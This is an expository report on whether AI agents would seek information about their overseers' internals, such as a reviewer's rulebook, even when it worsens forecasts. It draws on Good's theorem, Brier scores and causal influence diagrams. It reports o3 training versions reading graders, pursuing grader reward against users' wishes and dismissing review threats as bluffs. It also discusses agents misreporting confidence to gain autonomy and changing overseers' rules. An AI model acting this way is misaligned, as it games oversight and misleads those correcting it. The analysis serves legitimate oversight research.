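# Whether AI agents would seek information that worsens their predictions of overseers

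## The question and the ideas it needs

AI agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps, and most work under some form of oversight. A person, a committee or another program reviews what the agent did and decides whether to reward it during training, accept or reject its work or, in the extreme case, shut it down. The agent's success therefore depends on the overseer's judgement, and an agent with access to files or search tools can often find out more about that judgement before it acts. More information usually improves predictions, but not always. The question is whether an agent would look into how its overseer works even if doing so made its predictions of that overseer worse.

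No published paper appears to address exactly this question, so most of the evidence comes from work on related problems. Decision theorists have long studied when a rational agent should want information. Machine learning researchers have studied how extra inputs change a system's predictions. In recent tests of language-model agents, researchers watch whether a model opens a grading script or a safety report that it could have left alone.

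The question matters in practice because an agent that acts on false beliefs about its overseer may do something that neither the overseer nor anyone else wanted. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved partway through a training run that included no safety training. These versions often did what they believed their grader rewarded, even against the wishes of users or developers.

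### A reviewer, a log and a rulebook

Suppose a coding agent has written a patch (a small change to a program) that a reviewer will approve or reject. Before submitting it, the agent has time to read either a log of the reviewer's past verdicts or the reviewer's rulebook. The log shows that nine in ten patches of this kind were approved, and the rulebook contains the checks and thresholds that lead to those verdicts.

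The reviewer is the agent's *overseer*, the person, group or program that judges an agent's work and decides its reward, approval or shutdown. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the word in much the same way when it describes an overseer asking an AI system about the side effects of its plan. In *Internal target information for AI oversight*, the overseer must be able to affect the agent, for instance by shutting it down or training it further. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes one agent maximizing a reward that another agent controls. Many machine-learning papers use the word *grader* instead. Højmark and colleagues use it for a reward model in training, a scorer in an evaluation or a monitor in deployment, all of which are also overseers.

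The overseer's *internals* are whatever produces its verdicts: beliefs, a decision rule, code, plans. The rulebook belongs to them and the log does not. (In most writing on AI safety, "internals" means the inner workings of the AI system, which its overseers would like to read. Here the agent does the reading.)

A log of an overseer's decisions, however long, may not show what the overseer will do next. If every approved patch in the log was short and passed its tests, the log fits both "approve whatever passes its tests" and "approve whatever passes its tests and is short". An agent with a long patch cannot tell from the log which rule the overseer follows. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems. Someone who sees only a system's behaviour may be unable to tell which internal model governs it, and so what it will choose once conditions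 change, although they can sometimes rule out certain choices.

There is also some evidence that access to a model's internals helps beyond what its recorded behaviour shows. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an observer trained to answer checkable questions about what an assistant model does. Access to the assistant's internal state likely helped the observer oversee it better than outside models trained on the same data. The paper leaves open whether the observer reads that state or has just learned to model the assistant's behaviour well. Either way, it is natural to start by assuming that looking at the rulebook improves the agent's predictions, and any case where it worsens them needs an explanation.

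A *forecast* here is the probability that the agent believes an action by the overseer has, such as 0.9 for "the reviewer approves this patch". It can differ from the probability the agent reports. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) models an agent that states its confidence to a principal, who then decides whether to let it act alone. The agent cares about both accuracy and getting permission, so it can gain by reporting a number it does not believe.

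Predicting what an overseer will decide is different from predicting what is true. A reviewer may approve a patch with a bug in it, for example. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that does best when its answer matches its evaluator's. When the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, the agent's best policy is to give the evaluator's wrong answer. An agent may therefore know a lot about the world and little about its overseer, or the reverse. This report concerns only its knowledge of the overseer.

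### Expected utility, conditionalization and the Brier score

*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an approved patch has a utility of 10, a rejected one −20 and an unsent one 0. If the agent forecasts a 0.9 probability of approval, submitting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so an agent that maximizes expected utility submits the patch. If the forecast is 0.6, the expected utility of submitting is −2, so the agent doesn't submit it.

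The idea that real systems work like this is an assumption. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) uses the framework to ask when an AI agent would defer to a human, but grants that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. The framework gives a standard to compare behaviour with, which is a more modest use than describing how the systems work internally.

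*Conditionalization* is a rule for changing one's mind. On learning some evidence E, the agent replaces its probability for each claim A with the probability of A given E:

p(A | E) = p(A and E) / p(E)

Suppose the reviewer applies lenient rules on 80% of days and strict rules on 20%. The reviewer approves 95% of patches like this one under the lenient rules and 70% under the strict rules. The overall approval rate is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, which matches the log. If the agent opens the rulebook and finds the strict rules, its forecast falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the approval rate under those rules. If it had found the lenient rules, its forecast would have risen to 0.95.

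The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 0.9 forecast that a reviewer will approve scores 0.01 if the reviewer approves and 0.81 if the reviewer rejects. If the forecast is calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast of 0.9 happen nine times in ten, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

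Brier proposed the score at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to misstate what they thought. His version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its values are twice as large, and calibrated forecasts of 0.9 average 0.18.

Calibration alone does not earn a low score. In Brier's example it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who gave 0.3 every time would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.42 on Brier's scale, while the actual forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19. Information helps mainly in this way, by letting a forecaster tell one case from another. The price of error also has a simple form. If an event has a true frequency of p and the forecast is f, the expected score on the halved scale is

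p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

where p(1 − p) is the chance that remains even for someone who knows the true frequency, and (f − p)² is the penalty for being off.

### Three ways for information to make predictions worse

Take the agent that reads the rulebook correctly and conditionalizes. Four things can happen.

| Rules in force | Verdict | Probability | Brier score, rulebook closed (forecast 0.9) | Brier score, rulebook read |
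|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Approve | 76% | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Lenient | Reject | 4% | 0.81 | 0.9025 |
| Strict | Approve | 14% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Strict | Reject | 6% | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Average | | | 0.090 | 0.080 |

Reading the rulebook improves the agent's average score from 0.090 to 0.080. But in 18% of cases reading it makes the score worse, because the rules were strict and the reviewer approved anyway, or the rules were lenient and the patch still failed. We call this *bad luck*. Neth calls the evidence in such cases *misleading evidence*, meaning evidence that points towards a false claim.

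Information that was worth seeking can still make a prediction worse through bad luck, just as a reliable medical test that a doctor was right to order sometimes gives a false result. The agent can discover the bad luck only after the overseer's verdict, too late to use it in deciding whether to look. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) draws a related distinction between the value of information before anyone has inspected it and its value once the content is known, and adds that even the content does not settle what the information will turn out to be worth. If "information that worsens predictions" meant only bad luck, the answer to the question would be trivially yes, because every agent that ever learns anything takes that risk.

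Reading the rulebook can worsen the agent's forecasts if the agent often misreads it. Suppose the agent sometimes mistakes strict rules for lenient ones, or the reverse, and always trusts its reading. Each mistake puts its forecast 0.25 away from the true frequency, which adds 0.0625 to the expected score. If it misreads a share m of rulebooks, its average score is 0.080 + 0.0625m. This is worse than 0.090, the score with the rulebook closed, when the agent misreads more than 16% of rulebooks. An agent that misreads 40% averages 0.105, so it would have forecast better from the log alone.

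If the agent does not know that it misreads, this is an *unexpected loss*. It opens the rulebook expecting 0.080 and gets 0.105, and it cannot detect the difference from any single verdict. Language models do form wrong beliefs about their overseers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) point out in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that a model may correctly recognize a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that the test rewards it for always following instructions. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, researchers plainly told a late training version of o3 that humans would review its reasoning whenever it exploited a hint about its reward, and it often concluded that the threat was a bluff. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to generally reduce mistakes about graders. Showing an unexpected loss requires comparing agents that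 looked with agents that did not, because a false belief about an overseer does not by itself establish that the agent would have forecast better without looking.

The agent faces an *expected loss* if it knows in advance that looking will make its predictions less accurate. An ideal agent that knew it misread 40% of rulebooks would discount what it read, so a page that looked strict would move its forecast from 0.90 to about 0.88 rather than to 0.70. A theorem on free information implies that such an agent never expects to lose accuracy by looking. An expected loss therefore requires some departure from the ideal. The agent might foresee that it will take the page at face value even if it resolves beforehand not to. Neth argues that capable agents would have reason to doubt their own updating, since they are physical systems in which things go wrong. Alternatively, the reviewer might notice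 the snooping and change the rules, so that looking changes what the agent was trying to predict.

The main distinction is whether the agent expects the information to worsen its predictions, because expected and unexpected losses need different explanations. If the agent expects the loss, we need to explain what it gains in return. An unexpected loss may just be the result of a mistake that the agent hasn't noticed.

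### Two ways for an agent to seek information

"Would seek" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the agent compares the expected utility of acting with and without the rulebook, and opens the rulebook if the difference is worth the effort. This is *calculated* seeking. An agent can do this without a built-in desire for knowledge of its overseer, because such knowledge can help with very different goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* applies the same reasoning to self-preservation and power-seeking, which a capable system may adopt because they are useful for almost any objective. It distinguishes these from drives that a language model may acquire by imitating human text, without calculating that they are useful.

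Training can also leave an agent with a habit of looking. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that tended to come before a reward. If opening the grading script often came before a high score, the habit may survive in places where the script is out of date or too tangled to read. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can reliably take actions that earn high reward without reasoning about reward or representing it at all. They reserve the term "reward-seeking" for models that represent the grader and let their beliefs about it guide them. Some training versions of o3 frequently searched for the grader and read it, but we can't tell from the number of searches whether they came from habit or from reasoning about the grader.

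The distinction matters because the two kinds of agent behave differently when opening the rulebook would make their predictions less accurate. A calculating agent that expects this loss will leave the rulebook closed unless opening it brings something the agent values more than the lost accuracy. If it doesn't expect the loss, it will open the rulebook because it expects to gain from doing so. An agent with the habit will open it in either case, as long as its surroundings resemble those in which the habit formed. One can try to tell the two apart by making the rulebook useless to the agent, or penalizing the agent for opening it, in a way the agent can understand, and then watching whether it stops.

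Asking the agent is less reliable. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) let four models choose whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system. The models' explanations consisted almost entirely of expected-value reasoning and often cited the probability of a problem. But when Tafveez raised the stated probability from 10% to 70%, the share of runs in which a model inspected the evidence changed by at most 21 percentage points.

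## When information about an overseer has value

Suppose an overseer is either strict or lenient, with equal probability, and an agent must choose between bold work and cautious work. Bold work earns a reward of 10 if the overseer approves it and 0 if not. A strict overseer approves it with probability 0.1 and a lenient one with probability 0.9. Cautious work always earns a reward of 6.

An agent that doesn't know the overseer's type expects approval for bold work half the time (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9), which makes bold work worth 5. Cautious work is worth 6, so the agent chooses it. If the agent learns the type before choosing and the overseer is strict, bold work is worth only 1, so the agent stays cautious and gets 6. If the overseer is lenient, bold work is worth 9, so the agent switches. Each type has a probability of one half, so choosing after learning the type is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5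 × 9 = 7.5. The *value of information* is the difference, 7.5 − 6 = 1.5, and an agent that maximizes expected utility would give up as much as 1.5 in expected utility to learn the type.

Looking changes what the agent does only when the overseer is lenient, so all of the gain comes from that case. Looking can also leave the agent worse off, because a lenient overseer still rejects bold work one time in ten. The agent then gets 0 instead of the 6 it would have got from caution. Over all cases, the agent gains 4 from looking with probability 0.45, loses 6 with probability 0.05, and is otherwise unaffected, so the expected gain is again 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5.

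### Good's theorem

The example has a positive answer because of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. His short note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, was a reply to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Good proved that if an agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will conditionalize on what it learns, then choosing after receiving free evidence has at least as high an expected utility as choosing now.

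The proof takes a few lines. Let p(s) be the agent's probability that the world is in state s, and let u(a, s) be the utility of act a in that state. In the example the states are "strict" and "lenient", and bold work has a utility of 1 in one and 9 in the other. Choosing now is worth

maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

where maxₐ picks out the act with the largest total. Suppose instead that the agent first observes one of several possible results, e. It conditionalizes, so its probabilities become p(s | e), and it takes the act that is best by those new probabilities. Before looking, it does not know which result it will get, so it averages over them:

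Σₑ p(e) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | e) u(a, s)

By the definition of conditional probability, p(e) × p(s | e) is p(s and e). Choosing after the evidence is therefore worth

Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ p(s and e) u(a, s)

Summing p(s and e) over all the results gives p(s) back, so the value of choosing now can take the same form:

maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ p(s and e) u(a, s)

The two expressions differ only in whether maxₐ comes before or after the sum over results. When it comes after, the agent can choose the best act for each result instead of one act for all of them. This can't make the total smaller, because the agent could still choose the same act every time.

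In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government choosing tax regimes to maximize total income. It can impose one regime on the whole United States or give each state the regime that is best for that state. The tailored scheme produces at least as much income in every state as any uniform regime, so it produces at least as much in total.

The two values are equal when some single act is among the best after every possible result. The evidence then neither helps nor harms the decision, even if it is relevant. Suppose the agent in the example can't see the overseer's type but gets a report of it that is right 80% of the time, whichever type the overseer is. After a report of "lenient", bold work is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4. After a report of "strict", the agent stays cautious and gets 6. The report raises the agent's expected utility from 6 to 6.7, so it is worth 0.7,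 less than half as much as seeing the type. The break-even accuracy is 62.5%. If the report is right only 60% of the time, bold work is worth 5.8 even after a report of "lenient", so the agent does the cautious work whatever the report contains, and the report is worth nothing.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms presents the theorem as a graph. For this example, the horizontal axis shows the probability q that the overseer is lenient. An agent that chooses without knowing the overseer's type can expect the larger of 6 and 1 + 8q, which stays at 6 until q reaches 0.625 and then climbs to 9. An agent that will learn the type before choosing expects 6 + 3q, a straight line from 6 to 9. This line never falls below the first graph, and the gap between them is the value of learning the type. The gap is 1.5 at q = 0.5 and zero at both ends, where the agent already knows the type. It is widest,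 at 1.875, when q = 0.625. There the agent is indifferent between bold and cautious work, but it need not be most uncertain about the overseer.

Good had predecessors. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) credits the result to both Good and L. J. Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) set out the decision theory that the proof uses. The philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote a version in the 1920s, first published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). In Ramsey's version, the agent learns a fact that bears on its payoff only indirectly, by changing the probability of something else. An agent that reads an overseer's notes to predict a verdict learns this kind of fact. Ramsey found that the expected gain is positive unless the fact is irrelevant.

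In 1951 and 1953, the mathematician David Blackwell extended the comparison from having evidence or not to choosing between two sources of it. One source is worth at least as much as another to every expected-utility maximizer, whatever its goals, exactly when the second is a garbled copy of the first, meaning it could be produced from the first by adding noise. The 80% report is a garbled copy of the overseer's type. A log of past verdicts is a garbled copy of the reviewer's rulebook if the verdicts depend only on the rules and chance. In that case, the rulebook is at least as good as the log for an ideal agent whose payoff depends on the rules. For many pairs of sources, neither is a garbled copy of the other, and which one is better depends on the decision.

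### What the theorem assumes

The proof is short partly because it takes so much for granted. Skyrms makes several of the assumptions explicit, and Ahmed and Salow add others. Applied to an agent and its overseer, they are these:

1. The agent maximizes expected utility in Savage's sense. Acts and states together fix the consequences, and the probability of a state does not depend on which act the agent chooses. (Skyrms points out that the theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's rival theory, in which an act can count as evidence about the state.)
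2. The agent has one definite probability for each state and each possible result, rather than a range.
3. Looking costs nothing the agent cares about, including money, time and missed opportunities.
4. Looking does not change the state. Skyrms's example comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and, when the time comes to use it, explains that he has already lit it to make sure. An overseer who tightens the rules after noticing that the agent read them breaks the same assumption.
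5. The agent has the same acts available afterwards, with the same consequences. A reviewer who refuses all patches from anyone who has opened the rulebook would violate this.
6. The agent has the same goals afterwards, and it attaches no value to knowing or not knowing as such.
7. Exactly one of the possible results occurs, and the agent learns which one. Ahmed and Salow doubt that inexact perception, such as a glance at a clock without markings, works this way.
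8. The agent is certain that it will conditionalize on the result. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a parasite in his brain to make him update on the opposite of whatever he sees.
9. The agent is certain that it will then take the act that is best by its new probabilities. Skyrms's counterexample is a compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst option.

The last two assumptions concern what the agent believes about itself. An agent that would update perfectly, but doubts that it would, may have reason to decline free evidence. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim about informed decisions and attributes the problem to its presuppositions. Ahmed and Salow also accept that the proof is valid, and the dispute is over how often its assumptions hold.

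The proof above has the agent learn some result for certain, but the theorem doesn't require this. An agent that skims four thousand lines of grading code may only become more confident in a hunch. Graves extends the theorem to evidence of this kind, and Skyrms reduces the requirement further. The agent only has to regard looking as a way of learning, meaning that if it supposes it will end up with probability r for some claim, it now gives the claim probability r. Its present probability then equals the average of the probabilities it might end up with. The bent line in Skyrms's picture is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never runs below it. For any convex function, the average of its values at several points is at least its value at the average point (Jensen's inequality). This proves the theorem without specifying what the evidence was.

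An agent that knows it misreads rulebooks but expects to trust them anyway fails this condition. In the earlier example, it would move to 0.70 after reading a page that looks strict, though it knows in advance that such a page supports about 0.88. It does not regard its reading as a genuine way of learning, so the theorem gives it no reason to look at the page.

### The same theorem for accuracy

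The theorem applies to forecasts as well as decisions, because an act can be anything, including announcing a forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes the general approach, which keeps the states of the world but replaces acts with states of belief, and ordinary utility with a measure of how good a belief is in a given state, such as its accuracy.

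The measure here is the Brier score, with a minus sign because lower scores are better. The formula p(1 − p) + (f − p)² implies that an agent with probability p expects its best score from the forecast f = p, which means announcing what it believes. A score with this property is *proper*. Not every score is proper. If the penalty were the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without the square, an agent with a probability of 0.9 would expect a penalty of 0.18 for announcing 0.9 and only 0.10 for announcing 1. It would expect to gain by exaggerating, so its announcements would no longer match its beliefs.

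With a proper score, Good's theorem applies directly. The agent can announce a forecast now, or look first and then announce one. Looking first can't have a worse expected score. For the Brier score, the size of the improvement has a simple form. Write p′ for the forecast that the agent will have after the look. Before looking, it expects a score equal to the average of p′(1 − p′). Since the average of p′ is p, this works out as

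p(1 − p) − Var(p′)

where Var(p′) is the variance of the new forecast, the average squared distance between p′ and p. Evidence improves expected accuracy by exactly as much as it is expected to spread the forecast out.

In the rulebook example the variance is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.002 + 0.008 = 0.01, the amount by which reading the rulebook lowered the expected score. A report that is right 60% of the time was worthless to the agent choosing between bold and cautious work, because it never changed the choice. It would still improve the agent's expected accuracy, if only a little, because any evidence that might change a forecast makes the variance positive.

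Philosophers came to the accuracy version by asking why anyone should conditionalize. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) presents a proof by Brown that conditionalizing has the highest expected utility of any updating rule. Brown groups the possible worlds by the evidence that the agent would receive in them. Within each group, an agent that conditionalizes takes the act with the highest average utility, weighted by its present probabilities for the worlds in that group. No other rule can lead to a better act in any group, so none can have higher expected utility when the groups are added up. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, replace acts with beliefs and argue that conditionalizing maximizes expected epistemic utility, the purely cognitive value of a state of belief.

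Their result implies that looking at the evidence and conditionalizing on it is at least as good as not looking. Conditionalizing is at least as good as any other updating rule, including "keep the old forecast whatever the evidence shows", and an agent that follows that rule is exactly as accurate as one that never looked. Myrvold (2010), in *Epistemic Values and the Value of Learning*, argues for the conclusion directly. He requires a measure of epistemic value to be stable, a condition he defends on grounds of coherence over time, and derives that the expected epistemic value of a learning experience can't be negative.

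An ideal agent therefore cannot expect free evidence to worsen its forecast of an event that its acts do not affect. Such events include whether the overseer is strict and whether the overseer would approve a particular finished patch. This result does not cover some important cases, such as the overseer's verdict on work the agent has yet to choose, because the evidence may lead the agent to choose different work.

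The expected score in the theorem is an average over the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the reviewer stopped following the rulebook long ago and now approves nine patches in ten whichever rules are in force. An agent that doesn't know this will still move its prediction to 0.95 or 0.70 after reading. It will conditionalize correctly, but its actual average score will be 0.100 instead of the 0.080 it expects. Even an ideal agent can therefore have unexpected losses of this kind without contradicting the theorem.

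### A test that needs only a diagram

Calculating the value of an observation requires probabilities and payoffs, which nobody has for a real overseer. It is often clearer what depends on what, and a *causal influence diagram* records these dependencies as a graph, with nodes for decisions, utilities and ordinary facts. Arrows stand for causes, except that an arrow into a decision means the agent observes the fact at the other end before deciding. Analysts first used such diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what a machine-learning system will do if training makes it good at its objective.

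For the reviewer, split the internals into two parts, the beliefs behind the rules and the rules themselves. The beliefs cause the rules. The rules cause the verdicts in the log, and together with the agent's choice of work they cause the next verdict. The agent's payoff depends on that verdict and on the work. In short:

- beliefs → rules → next verdict → payoff
- rules → log
- work → next verdict, and work → payoff

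Here "work" is the decision. Whether a fact could help the agent depends on whether an open path connects it to the payoff, given what the agent already knows. The standard test for open paths is *d-separation*. It looks at every path between two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks the nodes in the middle. Three patterns can occur.

Suppose a reviewer's beliefs affect the next verdict only through the reviewer's rules (beliefs → rules → next verdict). Learning that the reviewer worries about security makes strict rules more likely, and therefore a rejection more likely. Once an agent knows the rules, learning about the worry doesn't improve its prediction of the verdict.

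In a fork, such as log ← rules → next verdict, the two ends share a cause. Past rejections in the log suggest strict rules, and strict rules make another rejection more likely. Again, knowing the middle node blocks the path.

A collider does the reverse, blocking a path until someone knows the middle node or something that the middle node causes. Suppose a broken test server could have caused some of the rejections in the log. Then two arrows meet at the log: server → log ← rules. Before the agent sees the log, knowing the server's state doesn't help it predict the rules. After it sees a log full of rejections, the two causes become competing explanations, and learning that the server was working makes strict rules more likely.

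A set of known facts d-separates two nodes if it blocks every path between them, and the two are then independent given those facts. The criterion for the value of information applies to a diagram with a single decision D and a fact X that D does not influence. X can have value for the decision only if at least one utility that D affects is not d-separated from X by D and the agent's other observations. The test treats D as known to exclude paths that run through the agent's own choice. A signal connected to the payoff only because the agent might act on it is useless, since the agent could have picked the best act without it.

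The table applies the test to the reviewer.

| What the agent already sees | Fact it might look at | Open path to the payoff | Can the fact have value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Beliefs | beliefs → rules → next verdict | Yes |
| The log | Beliefs | beliefs → rules → next verdict | Yes |
| The log | Rules | rules → next verdict | Yes |
| The log | State of the server | server → log ← rules → next verdict | Yes |
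| Nothing | State of the server | None | No |
| The rules in full | Beliefs | None | No |
| The rules in full | The log | None | No |

An agent that has seen the overseer's past verdicts can still benefit from seeing its internals. The log of verdicts is an effect of the overseer's rules, so it makes some rules more likely than others but does not block a path that runs through them. If the agent sees the rules in full, the log and everything behind the rules become worthless for this decision. A partial or unreliable reading does not block the path, because it is just another effect of the rules, like the log.

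The result also depends on which arrows the diagram leaves out. If the reviewer's worries directly sway borderline verdicts regardless of the rules, the diagram needs an arrow from beliefs to the next verdict. Knowing those beliefs can then have value even to an agent that already knows all the rules. This is probably the case for a human overseer with a written rubric. The diagram without that arrow is more plausible for an automated grader whose entire code the agent can read and follow.

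Everitt and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their diagram, an applicant's high school affects the quality of their education, and therefore their grade, while gender affects neither. The predictor can gain from seeing an applicant's school but not their gender.

They also prove that the criterion is complete, meaning that no test using only the diagram could do better. Whenever the criterion leaves a path open, some choice of probabilities and payoffs gives X positive value. An open path allows the payoff to depend on X, but the best achievable payoff might be the same with or without seeing X, as it was with the report that was right 60% of the time. The proof therefore has to construct a case in which seeing X raises the best achievable payoff. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the simplest example.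 A player gets 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin landed and 0 otherwise. Seeing the coin raises the best expected score from 0.5 to 1, so the value of seeing it is 0.5.

### Several decisions and a supervised agent

Most agents make many decisions during a task, so the single-decision test has to be adapted. Information can be useless at an early step because the agent can get it later. It can also be useful at an early step only because it improves a later choice.

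van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, treat this case. The procedure, which Nilsson and Lauritzen had proposed in 2000, goes through the observation arrows in the diagram and deletes any that cannot carry useful information by the d-separation test. Deleting one arrow may make another useless, so the procedure repeats until nothing more can go. The order of deletion makes no difference to what is left. Nilsson and Lauritzen had already shown that an observation has no value if its arrow disappears. van Merwijk and colleagues prove the converse for observations of facts, as opposed to the agent's own past decisions: if the arrow survives, some choice of probabilities and payoffs gives the observation positive value.

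The agent's later decisions complicate the proof. Suppose the payoff is 1 when the agent's final output matches a hidden bit. If the agent can also observe the bit at its second step, it has no need to observe it at the first and pass it on, because it can do anything at the first step and still score 1. The proof avoids this problem by adding a second task that tests what the agent knew at its first step, so that later observations can't make up for not knowing it then.

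The result holds for *soluble* diagrams, where the decisions can be ordered so that the agent can find the best policy for each one without knowing which policies it followed earlier. This condition is always met if the agent remembers everything it saw and did, or forgets only what no longer matters. Carey notes that no complete criterion exists for other diagrams, such as one where two decisions affect the same payoff and each is made without observing the other. Two copies of an agent working on the same patch without contact would be an example.

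The paper applies its criterion to an AI system under supervision, modeled as a supervision POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting step by step in a world whose full state the agent can't see. At every step, a human suggests an action, and the AI system sees the suggestion before acting. The criterion removes none of the arrows from suggestions to actions, so each suggestion can have value. This gives a formal basis to a 2017 claim by Milli and colleagues that such an agent can learn about its reward through the human's orders. The same is true of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a related model in which the human's actions also change the world directly.

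In this example, the orders have the same role for the agent as the log had for the reviewer. They are outputs of the overseer, and they matter as evidence of what led the overseer to give them. Even an agent with no built-in respect for the human therefore has a reason to pay attention to what the human says, though paying attention doesn't guarantee that it will obey or be safe. The example fixes the human's policy in advance and treats the human as part of the environment, so it does not cover an overseer who changes behaviour in response to what the agent looks at.

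### What the diagram leaves open

The criterion shows which facts can have value, but not how much. The diagram in the strict-or-lenient example is the same whatever the payoffs are, but seeing the overseer's type would be worth 2 if cautious work yielded 5, and nothing if it yielded 9. An agent that must spend time or money to look needs to know the amount, so a surviving arrow does not establish that even an ideal agent would look. Van Merwijk and colleagues present this as a tradeoff, since the method misses distinctions that depend on numbers but works when the numbers are unknown.

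Access to files may let an agent change its overseer as well as learn about it. Carey defines the *value of control* as how much an agent's best expected utility rises when it can set a fact rather than take it as given. In the strict-or-lenient example, an agent that could make the overseer lenient would do bold work, with an expected utility of 9. Control would be worth 3, twice as much as looking. So if an agent opens the file that holds the reviewer's rules, an observer can't infer from the value of information alone that it did so only to read them.

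Finally, both the theorem and the diagrams describe the best available policy, which is what an agent would do if it chose optimally for the model's objective, using probabilities that fit the model. A trained system may never have encountered a situation where looking helped, or may look out of habit where it doesn't. Carey's thesis states that its worked examples are theoretical and that it contains no experiments on AI systems. A "no" in the table is still useful for testing such systems. If an agent has the full rules and understands them but still searches for the beliefs behind them, the payoff in the diagram does not explain the search. Either the diagram lacks an arrow, the agent wants something else, or it is not choosing by calculation.

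## Why an agent may accept worse forecasts for better decisions

Good's theorem does not guarantee better forecasts of the overseer's verdict on work the agent has not yet chosen, because what the agent learns may change its choice. An agent that reasons correctly can therefore expect that looking at the overseer's internals will worsen its forecasts of verdicts, and still have good reason to look.

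The argument has three premises:

1. The agent wants reward and places no value on accurate forecasts.
2. What it finds in the overseer's internals can change which action is best.
3. The better action has a less certain result than the action it would have taken without looking.

An agent that wants reward will seek information that may help it find a better action. If that action is also riskier, the overseer's verdicts will be harder to predict, so the agent's forecasts will get worse on average.

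The earlier example of the strict or lenient overseer fits all three premises, if we add that both types always approve cautious work.

| What the agent knows | Work it does | Forecast of approval | Expected Brier score | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the type | Cautious | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| The overseer is strict | Cautious | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| The overseer is lenient | Bold | 0.9 | 0.09 | 9 |
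| Average after looking | | | 0.045 | 7.5 |

Without looking, the agent does cautious work, forecasts approval with certainty and is always right. If it looks and finds a lenient overseer, it switches to bold work, where even the best possible forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.09. Looking therefore raises its average Brier score from 0 to 0.045 and its expected reward by 1.5. The agent can calculate both numbers in advance, so it expects to lose accuracy and accepts this in exchange for reward.

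### Whether the predictions are really worse

In one sense, learning the type makes the agent better at predicting its overseer. Suppose the agent had to do bold work whatever it learned. Without knowing the type, it would forecast approval at 0.5, with an expected score of 0.25. Knowing the type, it would forecast 0.1 or 0.9, with an expected score of 0.09 in either case. For cautious work, the score is 0 whether or not the agent knows the type. Learning the type therefore doesn't worsen the expected score for either kind of work, as the theorem requires.

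The two parts of the expected score, chance p(1 − p) and the penalty for error (f − p)², separate the two effects. For bold work, looking removes a penalty of 0.4² = 0.16 and leaves 0.09 from chance. The informed agent incurs no penalty on anything it submits, so its score of 0.045 comes entirely from chance. The uninformed agent avoided chance by doing only work that every overseer approves. Similarly, a weather forecaster who moves from a desert to a rainy coast will probably score worse there, even after good training in meteorology.

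Whether the agent's forecasts have become worse depends on the purpose of scoring them. If the concern is that an agent will act on false beliefs about its overseer, the example gives no reason to worry, since reading the rulebook brings the agent's beliefs closer to the truth. But a developer who scored only the forecasts for submitted work would see the agent lose its perfect record and might conclude that the rulebook had confused it. To avoid this mistake, the developer could ask for forecasts on a fixed set of patches, including some the agent would never submit, and have the overseer judge them all. With one bold and one cautious patch in the set, the average score would improve from 0.125 to 0.045 after the agent read the rulebook.

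### Where the argument can fail

The premise about reward seems to fit some systems, such as the training versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied. But the conclusion can fail if reward depends on forecast accuracy. Suppose each unit of Brier score reduces the agent's reward by λ points. Once the agent knows that the overseer is lenient, bold work is worth 9 − 0.09λ and cautious work is still worth 6, so bold work is better only while λ is below about 33. Above that, the agent may still look, since looking doesn't reduce its reward, but it stays cautious and its forecasts stay perfect. An agent rewarded only for its forecast score would never accept worse forecasts in exchange for better decisions.

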